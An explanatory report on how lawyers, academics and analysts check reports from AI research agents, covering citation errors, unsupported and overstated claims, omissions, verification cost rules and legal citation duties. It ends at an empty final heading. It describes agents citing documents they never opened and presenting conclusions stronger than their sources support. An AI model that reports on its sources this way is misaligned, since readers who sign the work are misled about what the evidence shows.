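# How professionals check the output of AI research agents

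## What a research agent delivers and what there is to check

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans and runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell one, usually under the name "deep research". The report can be several thousand words long and cite dozens of sources. Lawyers, academics and financial analysts use such reports in work they sign. They can accept a report, check parts of it or redo the research. The sensible choice depends on what the agent delivers and what can be wrong with it.

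### From question to report

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* outlines a process with few steps for the user. The user describes the result they need, can choose websites or upload files to control the sources, and can edit a research plan that the system proposes. The search then runs by itself, though the user can watch and interrupt it. The user receives a report with a table of contents, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity.

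The system works in a loop that the user doesn't see. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, research agents increasingly share one design, in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. A single web search has no update step, in which a new name or a contradiction can change the plan and lead to further searches. *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI's launch text of February 2025, describes how the company used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on hard browsing tasks to train its model to plan a search over many steps and backtrack.

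Many research agents divide the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source agents, including Nvidia's AI-Q. In AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline, searchers reduce web pages to summaries and short extracts, researchers write notes from those, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, because each handover can drop a qualification or misplace a citation. Only 3.8% of the extracts that AI-Q's searchers copied word for word had mistakes. In summaries that merged all the pages found for a query, 62% of the sampled sentences had mistakes, as did 71% in the researchers' notes. These figures are rough. They come from 20 questions and were marked by an AI judge that matched human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences, and a missing citation counted as a mistake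 just as an invented fact did. But in all three systems, the steps that summarise one document at a time made the fewest mistakes.

The reader sees only the result of this process. An activity history helps a little, but Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that such logs record which searches an agent ran and which papers it retrieved, but not which passage supports a particular claim.

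A citation also doesn't show that the agent opened the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the traces of two models with web search on 65 research questions. GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458. GPT Luna 5.6 worked almost entirely from search-result snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. A professional who opened one of the other cited documents would often have seen text that the agent had not.

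### The ways a report can be wrong

Suppose a report on hospital policy contains this sentence: "Home visits by nurses cut readmissions of elderly patients by 30% (Larsen and Osei, 2019)." This example, including the citation, is invented. The sentence can mislead a reader in at least five ways.

Larsen and Osei may never have written such a paper. An existence check tests whether a cited source is real and is the one named. The checker follows the link or searches for the title in a library database. This also catches a less serious error, a real paper cited with the wrong year, journal or first author. A dead link may point to a page that once existed, so it isn't proof that the source was invented.

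Even if the paper exists and the link opens, the 30% may apply only to patients with heart failure, or Larsen and Osei may have counted emergency visits instead of readmissions. Catching such errors takes a support check, which means reading the source to see whether it supports the claim. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main effort is in finding the relevant passage, which may not exist, rather than in reading it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports a real case. GPT-6 Sol was asked whether anyone had studied if a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. It answered that the question was substantially studied, but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings, with much more of each user's history.

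Even if Larsen and Osei did find a 30% fall in readmissions of elderly patients, their study may be a pilot with 60 patients at one hospital, the journal may have retracted it, or a larger trial may have overturned it in 2024. The agent's sentence would still match the paper, so a reader also has to check the source's date, method and sample, and what later researchers made of it. *DeepFact* (2026) includes a taxonomy of errors in research reports, which lists outdated or retracted sources cited without a caveat and general claims drawn from one small study. Agents do not reliably filter out bad material. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which research agents had access to fabricated files as well as the open web, and false conclusions from those files ended up in final reports as the agents' own answers.

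Checking each sentence of a report does not show what the report leaves out. If three later trials found no effect of home visits and the report omits them, every sentence in it could still pass an existence check, a support check and an appraisal of its source. To find the omission, the reader needs knowledge of the field, a search of their own, or a rerun, which means putting the same question to the same agent or another one and comparing the answers.

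The report may also reason badly from sound material. It might go on to say, "Hospitals that want fewer readmissions should therefore fund home visits." If Larsen and Osei merely compared patients who accepted visits with patients who declined them, the advice does not follow, because healthier patients may have been more likely to accept. Singha Roy and colleagues call a related fault "smoothing", a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited evidence taken together. In one of their examples, a report combined three techniques for reducing the computation that language models need. Each had worked in some setting, and no cited source had tested them together, yet the report concluded that the combination would let very large models run without slowing down. Checking citations one at a time will often miss this, so the reader has to compare the conclusion with what all the sources support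 together.

The sentence about home visits would pass an existence check in all of these cases except the invented paper, because the link opens and the title is on the right subject.

### How much there is to find

Invented links were common in reports from 2025 systems. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy from any date. By that test, 13.3% of the links from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research were invented, and 18.5% failed to open for any reason. For OpenAI's deep research, the figures were 3.5% and 10.1%. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages were probably real. The Google agent cited 113 links per question on average, so about fifteen per report counted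 as invented. Software can remove most of them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, dead links in the final answers fell below 1%.

Newer systems do better, with exceptions. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) ran seven research agents five times each on a question about a heart-muscle protein and looked up every reference by hand. Five agents invented no references, including those of the GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generation, but Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of 60 and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Errors in reference details also seem to be getting rarer. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) examined references from ChatGPT Deep Research as of mid-2025.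 Every paper existed, but 22% of the entries had an error in the title, author or another field. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no such error in 40 references in July 2026, though on a single project. Checking whether a leading system's references exist will therefore often turn up no problems, and a clean result is little evidence that the sources support the claims.

The most common problem with citations is that the cited page doesn't support the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents in their own set-up. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The cited page supported the claim in 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them. As the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from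 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates are probably somewhat harsh, because the AI judge failed a claim whenever the page left it unsettled, and the method applied a single citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. But *DeepTRACE*, an audit of public search and research tools, also found that the tools' own listed sources did not support large fractions of their statements. The newest models still make overstated claims. On questions drawn from newly accepted papers, Zyskind looked at 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question and found that 34 were wrong.

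Claims that contradict their sources are much rarer than claims that lack full support. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems, which wrote 1,440 memos on 30 companies from fixed sets of official filings, without web search. Depending on the system, the filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims and fully supported 37% to 47%. Much of the rest had partial support or was opinion that no filing could settle. Even a low error rate per claim can make errors common across memos. If each of *n* claims has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a memo contains at least one wrong claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 45% for 50 claims at 1.2%. In the study, 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Errors also clustered, with an average of three in each faulty memo from OpenAI's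 Codex. Human reviewers upheld 94% of a sample of the contradictions that an automatic checker had found. However, the paper leaves blank the results of its audit of "verified" claims, so the number of contradictions the checker missed is unknown.

Omissions are harder to count, because someone has to decide what a complete report would contain. Evaluators usually compare the report's sources with an expert's reference list. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and a retest with newer agents reached 25%. The best agent Romanov and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8, found 54% of an expert's 19 references on average, with individual runs ranging from 37% to 74%.

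Human reference lists are a doubtful standard for judging an agent's search. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge rated only 51% of the papers in such lists as even moderately relevant. In Hell and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Deep Research found 119 papers that the experts had missed but accepted as relevant. An agent that finds a quarter of the papers on an expert's list may therefore have missed much of what matters, or may just have read different papers.

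Singha Roy and colleagues rate faulty inference on a five-point scale, where a score of 3 or more marks a conclusion as materially overstated. On one of their four sets of questions, an AI judge gave such scores to 29% of conclusions from GPT Luna 5.6, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with the judge on only 62% of the claims it had scored 3 or more, so the true shares may well be lower, but the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages.

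### Kinds of evidence about checking

Each kind of evidence on how many of these errors professionals look for is biased in its own way.

Surveys reach many people but rely on what those people say they do. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents said that they cross-check AI output against outside sources. That figure is probably too high, because respondents know that a careful person is supposed to check. The user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded what people did instead. With every chatbot, they hovered over or clicked on a reference less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

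The gap between the two studies does not measure how far people exaggerate, because the studies had different participants and questions, and a person can cross-check without using the chatbot's references. The gap does mean that a person's statement that they routinely check answers is, on its own, weak evidence that they do. Responses also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) moderately agreed that they often double-check AI answers, but were close to neutral on whether they assume the answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

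Usage logs aren't biased by people's wish to look careful, but they both overcount and undercount checks. They overcount when someone opens a page without reading it, and undercount when a lawyer looks up a case in a separate database, which leaves no click.

In interviews, people can explain why they checked or skipped something, which logs don't record. The participants are usually a few dozen volunteers who have some interest in the subject and rely on memory. Think-aloud observation avoids the reliance on memory because people voice their thoughts in front of a researcher as they work through a task, but few people skip a check while someone is watching.

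In an experiment, researchers can deliberately plant mistakes in the material, called seeded errors, so they know how many there are to find. But the task is artificial. Participants have no client or reputation at stake, which may make them careless, and if the instructions mention errors, they may look harder than they would at work. Averages from experiments can also hide large differences between participants. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded 82 people consulting sources outside the chatbot on all six questions and 63 doing so on none.

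Court records document errors in real legal work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues mention, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had fabricated. Such records include only the failures that somebody noticed, and they do not count the filings that lawyers checked properly. They probably also overrepresent invented cases, because an opponent with a legal database can quickly establish that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it was cited for something the court never held.

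## How professionals decide what to check

Checking every claim in a research agent's report is rarely practical. When Rao and colleagues tested Google's agent, it cited an average of 113 links per question. At six minutes a link, a reader would need more than eleven hours to compare every source with the report.

Many people check AI output only some of the time. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. They found that 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said it depends on the situation and 11% said they never do. The 38% is probably too high, because some people who said they always verify also admitted relying on the chatbot's summaries without question.

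One respondent was more likely to verify an answer the more harm a mistake could do, the less they could judge it from their own knowledge, and the more illogical it seemed. Other users also consider how much time they have and how confident they are in the tool. Nearly all the evidence comes from users of chatbots and coding agents. Research agents write longer reports with more citations, so their users may choose what to check differently.

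### A rule for a single check

Most of these grounds fit into one inequality. A claim is worth checking when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* is the loss if the error slips through, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. Both sides have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

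Take the invented claim that home visits by nurses cut readmissions of elderly patients by 30%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and that reading the cited paper takes six minutes and would reveal the error nine times out of ten. If the figure is going into a funding application, a mistake might take 600 minutes to fix. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 600 = 27 minutes, which is more than the six it takes, so it is worth making. If the figure is going into an internal note, where a mistake would take 60 minutes to fix, the check saves an average of only 2.7 minutes and the reader should skip it. The check breaks even when a mistake would take about 133 minutes to fix.

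The rule also gives the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. With a loss of 600 minutes, the six-minute check is worthwhile as long as more than about 1.1% of such claims are wrong. If a professional could lose a client or a licence over the mistake, and would work 6,000 minutes to avoid that, the threshold falls to 0.11%.

Each kind of check needs its own calculation of whether it is worth the time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, assumes that early effort finds the obvious errors and that deeper checks, such as recomputing a result or asking a specialist, take more and more effort. Quick checks can therefore be worthwhile even when errors are rare. If one citation in 200 is invented and missing it would lose 600 minutes, a one-minute existence check that always finds it prevents an average loss of three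 minutes. The same reasoning applies to whole tools. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies fields from a form, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

Checkers can also choose how long to read a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In one example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Lijo's formula then gives about nine minutes of reading for a draft with a 5% chance of containing a defect. A reader who wrongly put that chance at 0.5% would not check at all, and would lose about 16 minutes per draft on average compared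 with one who read for nine minutes.

### Stakes, deadlines and knowledge

Interviews suggest that many people apply something like this rule without doing the arithmetic. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight students and four working professionals, all regular users of generative AI, about times they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. Participants said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One professional would not use output directly for high-priority work but readily accepted it when the stakes were low.

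A much larger survey found similar reasons. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used such tools at least weekly. For each example, they asked whether the person had thought critically, and why or why not. Fear of a bad outcome was a motive for 116 participants, including a pharmacist who double-checked her professional development records because an error might lead to suspension. Among the reasons for not thinking critically, 83 participants mentioned trust in or reliance on the AI, 55 a trivial task and 44 a lack of time. These counts come from free-text answers, so they show which reasons occur to people, but not how often each reason decides whether they think critically.

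Under time pressure, even people who normally check AI output check it less. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes participants in hackathons, timed events where teams build software, who preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a test of an interface that links an AI's claims to evidence in scholarly papers. Participants had about twenty minutes for a task, and over half said time limits kept them from using the evidence properly. One said they had relied on the AI more and checked less than they otherwise would have.

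Skipping a check before a deadline can be consistent with the rule. In the last hour before a submission, a minute may be worth five ordinary ones because of the other work left to finish. The six-minute check on home visits then takes the equivalent of 30 ordinary minutes, more than the 27 it saves. But a deadline doesn't reduce the loss if the claim is wrong, and a person in a hurry can easily forget to weigh that loss. One graduate student whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", and accepted that the work might be worse.

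Knowing a subject well can lead professionals to check less or to check more. One respondent in Ryser and colleagues' survey checked more when they knew less. Lee and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 30% higher odds of reporting critical thought, and 58 participants described trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they did not know the field.

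Both patterns make sense. An expert can notice a wrong figure just by reading it. A newcomer has to find and understand an outside source, so the same check takes more effort and is less likely to succeed. But the claim is just as likely to be wrong when a newcomer reads it, and people often turn to a research agent because they do not know a subject well. By the rule, a newcomer with a lot at stake should still do the harder check or ask someone who knows the field.

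### Shortcuts in another trade

Software developers have more experience than most professionals in overseeing agents that work alone for long stretches. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line going into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" when building a prototype for a demonstration.

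Between these extremes, the developers relied on four shortcuts. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the output, the agent's stated reasons and its summary of changes for anything out of place. When they worked with a programming language or library they did not know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a language he had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues call the result "good enough" review and regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work agents produce.

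How far this applies to research reports is uncertain. The nearest equivalent of reviewing the plan is approving the research plan that some agents propose before they search, but this gives little evidence that the final claims match their sources. Tests are harder to replace. A code test gives a clear pass or fail and, although it can miss a defect, it runs the code itself. The easiest automatic test of a report is whether its links open, and a link can open on a page that contradicts the claim. Working links are therefore a much weaker signal than passing tests.

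### Readers who never make the decision

The rule assumes that the reader thinks of checking, but sometimes they don't. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which app and website designers used chatbots and other AI tools to plan a redesign of Netflix's mobile app. The 27 designers with at least six years of experience brought up invented answers themselves and wanted to verify what they got, though many did not know how until they came across tools that cite sources. Of the 15 designers with less than three years of experience, some found the answers persuasive and rated them as highly trustworthy, often without having heard that chatbots make things up. Others knew about the problem but found separate checking cumbersome.

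The juniors' workshop was shorter than the other one, and Yoon and colleagues do not say how many juniors fell into each group. The tools included Bard, which Google has since renamed, so the juniors' ignorance may partly reflect when the workshop took place. Around the end of 2024, 82% of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed had heard of hallucination, the usual name for such inventions. The juniors who knew about the risk and still found checking tedious are the more lasting concern, because telling them about it again would not make checking any easier.

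People who know the risk can also fail to notice their own lapses. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed lowered their scrutiny on purpose. One said they knew that accepting output unread was not good, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards. A graduate student said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another interviewee said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led to more careful checking, at least for a time.

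Participants described long exchanges in which they kept approving steps or telling the agent to fix something without thinking about the content. In the programming experiment that followed the interviews, participants were often confident even as they missed defects.

Twelve people are too few to show how common either kind of lapse is, and the researchers had asked specifically for occasions of careless acceptance. The interviews do show that a survey question about checking habits will miss some lapses, because people cannot report what they did not notice. Readers can discover an invented article by accident, when a search for it finds nothing, but they are much less likely to notice that a real article says something slightly different from the report.

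### Does trust in the tool reduce checking?

In the study by Lee and colleagues, participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, and they reported it less often when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds of critical thinking (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69, and e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). But general trust in generative AI showed no link to critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.01). This is plausible because the same person can be sure that ChatGPT will polish an email and doubt its advice on drug doses.

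The survey cannot show that confidence causes the drop in scrutiny, because participants described their own past tasks at a single point in time. An easy task may raise confidence and also make scrutiny pointless. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional never thought about checking it, which probably did no harm. The survey also counted setting goals and rewriting prompts as critical thinking, so its figure of 555 of 936 is not a rate of checking. In describing what they did, 114 participants mentioned comparing output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned examining the sources the AI had cited.

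Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions whether checking depends on trust. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, about 70% of them students, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% that they generally trust the chatbot's answers. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, which careful writers do however good they think their draft is. Some respondents described it that way, including one who usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data but always checked its response. The things people said they always verify also suggest a routine, with 68% naming factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.

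The evidence that trust and checking are independent is weaker than the correlation suggests. Pyae measured each with a single question, and imprecise measures pull a correlation towards zero. When Pyae removed five respondents who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This still shows no clear link, but a modest one remains possible. Both questions were also about general habits, so the survey could not show whether people check less on the tasks where they are most confident. Lee and colleagues found their strong link at that task level and, like Pyae, found none for general trust, so the two surveys are compatible.

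Unlike the two surveys, *The Decision to Verify* measured checking directly, with a browser extension that recorded which pages people opened while they answered six questions with a chatbot's help. The results support part of Pyae's view, since most people consulted outside sources either on every question or on none. But trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor in the analysis of whether people consulted them, and people with more trust were much less likely to open an outside page.

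This study is limited because its participants came from an online panel, were offered £0.10 per question for accuracy, and rated their trust only after finishing the task. Still, records of behaviour deserve more weight here than what people say about their habits. The most likely interpretation is that checking is mostly a personal routine, which people who trust chatbots are less likely to have acquired.

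### Where people depart from the rule

A fixed routine departs from the rule, under which the same person would check some claims and skip others. The most important of the more specific departures is that people do not know *p*. Published error rates differ widely between systems and kinds of error, and they rarely cover the subject at hand, so people rely on their impression of the tool, which forms quickly. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for literature reviews rated their trust in its reports without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. None of them had completed a review with it, so they had little basis for estimating its error rate.

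A reader has to check many claims to establish that *p* is low. If all *n* checked claims are correct, the reader can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Twenty correct claims in a row are compatible with an error rate of 14%. In the funding application, where the check isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below 1.1%, a reader would need about 270 correct claims in a row, from the same agent on similar questions, before skipping it on that ground. Many people decide much sooner. One professional in Dissanayake and colleagues' study examined the system's work at first, then left it to continue the task once it seemed to be doing a good job.

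Looking for odd claims is a reasonable way to guess *p*, since an answer that clashes with what the reader knows is more likely to be wrong. But many errors of research agents, such as a conclusion slightly stronger than its source, do not look odd. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants were more likely to open outside pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely to do so when the chatbot was wrong.

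People also misjudge *L* when somebody else bears the loss. A participant in Lee and colleagues' survey who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left verification to another part of the team. That is sensible if the other team does verify, but if its members assume the writer already has, mistakes go out unchecked. A salesperson had little time to think about the AI's output because he or she risked being fired for missing a daily quota. Checking took time the salesperson needed to meet the quota, while an error might do no harm, or might harm a customer instead.

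When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess too high. In Lijo's model, when a defect takes five minutes on average to find, a reader who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses about 34 minutes per draft, as long as more than 8.5% of drafts contain a defect. A reader who overestimates it tenfold loses seven minutes.

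## Whether lawyers check the authorities an agent cites

A lawyer who files a brief has less freedom than most professionals to decide what to check. The duty to check is clearest in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judges suspended two immigration lawyers for six months over briefs that cited invented cases, and told lawyers who practice before the court to read everything a filing cites, whether or not AI drafted it. The two lawyers had argued that the invented cases concerned points that were neither decisive nor hotly disputed. Low stakes can justify skipping a check under the rule p × d × L > c, but the judges rejected the argument because a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for every authority in it.

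It is much harder to establish whether lawyers do what the duty requires. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often they open the authorities an AI tool cites. The evidence consists of a few small interview studies, court records of lawyers caught failing to check, and surveys that are mostly about use and trust. Most of it concerns chatbots and legal drafting tools rather than research agents.

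### The steps of a check

An American legal citation shows where to find a case. For example, *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098, 1108 (9th Cir. 2014) refers to a case that starts on page 1098 of volume 764 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The lawyer is relying on page 1108, and the brackets give the court and the year.

To check a citation, a lawyer first types its volume and page into a legal database. One brief in *LNU v. Blanche* cited "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962", a case that does not exist.

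If the database returns a case, the lawyer compares its name, court and date with those in the citation, because the cited volume and page can belong to a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that cited 995 F.2d 348 as a case about grand jury subpoenas, but that citation belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The court matters because judges must follow some courts and may ignore others.

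The lawyer then turns to the cited page, known as the pinpoint or pincite, and checks any quotation against it word for word. The *LNU* briefs attributed a real sentence about asylum seekers' credibility to the wrong case, *Kamalthas*.

Reading the passage also lets the lawyer judge whether it supports the proposition, which is the legal form of the support check. The same lawyers cited *Singh v. Gonzales* for the idea that minor translation errors do not justify disbelieving an asylum seeker. The case exists, but it concerned a late request to reopen proceedings. Anyone who opens the case can see that mismatch, but it is harder to notice when a passage on the right subject only describes one side's argument, which the judges went on to reject.

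Finally, the lawyer has to check that the case is still good law, meaning that no later court or statute has undone it. Lawyers do this with a citator, a database that lists how later courts have treated each decision. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, relied on the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

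An answer can pass all these steps and still mislead. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* describes an AI system that finds a leading competition judgment and presents its economic test as compulsory in every later case. The judgment is real and does apply the test, but other cases show that courts need not use it. A lawyer has to know those cases or search for them to catch the error.

Checking that a case exists does not show that it supports the point it is cited for, as the *LNU* lawyers' attempted correction illustrates. When they discovered the two invented cases, they asked the court to substitute real ones with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither replacement supported the points for which the lawyers had cited the invented cases. The judges said that a lawyer must do more than confirm that citations "are real and the subject matter roughly on point".

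### What software can check

Software is now good at finding cited cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the free tools of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the CourtListener database of court opinions. Its Citation Lookup page finds the case behind one citation at a time, and a version for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Commercial citators have long flagged overruled cases for subscribers, and the Free Law Project is building a free citator. To catch a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, Hicks recommends "a careful read".

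Even looking up a citation takes some judgement, because free databases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%.

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well AI finds false legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong, which they took from earlier research and checked by hand. Some of the planted errors were citations that led to no case or combined one case's name with another's reporter citation. Others were wrong page numbers, quotations with a word or two changed, or misstatements of what a case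 had decided. AI agents then searched CourtListener and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt.

With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer who checked only the citations that GPT-5 flagged would find that more than half were sound, and would still miss about one error in six.

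GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong pages. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with pages to limited access. The page numbers of many opinions are available only through the subscription services Westlaw and Lexis, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Length is another obstacle. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which had a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000.

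Better access wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether 14 model configurations could tell if a cited page supported a claim when they were given the page's text. The models detected 93% to 100% of the citations in which Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When only the page number had been changed, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic, a shortcut the Ninth Circuit forbids lawyers to take.

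Some of these misses may not be model errors, since a neighbouring page can also support a claim. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Newer models released since both tests may do better.

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations. At those rates, if five of a document's 100 citations pointed to the wrong page, the model would flag about 15 citations. Three of those would be real errors, and two errors would remain among the 85 or so it passed. A lawyer with time to read only 15 cases would do much better reading the flagged ones than picking 15 at random, but one who has to vouch for all 100 citations would still have to read the other 85.

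Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, argues that people cannot realistically verify every AI-generated assertion by hand, and that lawyers need tools that find likely errors quickly. The company sells such tools, but its concern about volume is reasonable. The Ninth Circuit allows lawyers to delegate research and drafting but holds them responsible for reading what they cite. Under its order, lawyers who cannot read every authority in a brief must cite fewer.

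### How often legal research tools are wrong

A lawyer might reasonably expect to check less when a tool is built on a legal database, and legal publishers encouraged that belief. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext claimed that CoCounsel, the assistant it then sold, did not make up facts.

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested such claims in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. By that definition, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete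 answers to more than 60% of the questions. The publishers could still have believed their claims, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer, and LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucination.

These figures describe products from 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's tools. People still cite them because little has replaced them. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit called them the most recent independent data it knew of. Its order also seems to swap the two companies' figures, giving 17% for Westlaw and 33% for Lexis, although Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more. Checking only that the article exists would not catch this mistake, which is clear from the article's first few pages.

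In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that experienced defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The defenders' office found problems in 66% of the answers, but that figure isn't comparable with the Stanford rates because it includes answers that were incomplete or too long. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that led to no case, or to a different case, fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

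*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) comes closest to testing research agents, because it checks the citations in long Chinese legal research reports. The other studies test individual tasks, often with tools that vendors have since changed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, calls each study a snapshot of particular tools on specific tasks. A lawyer will probably not find an independent figure for a particular product's current error rate.

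### What lawyers say they do

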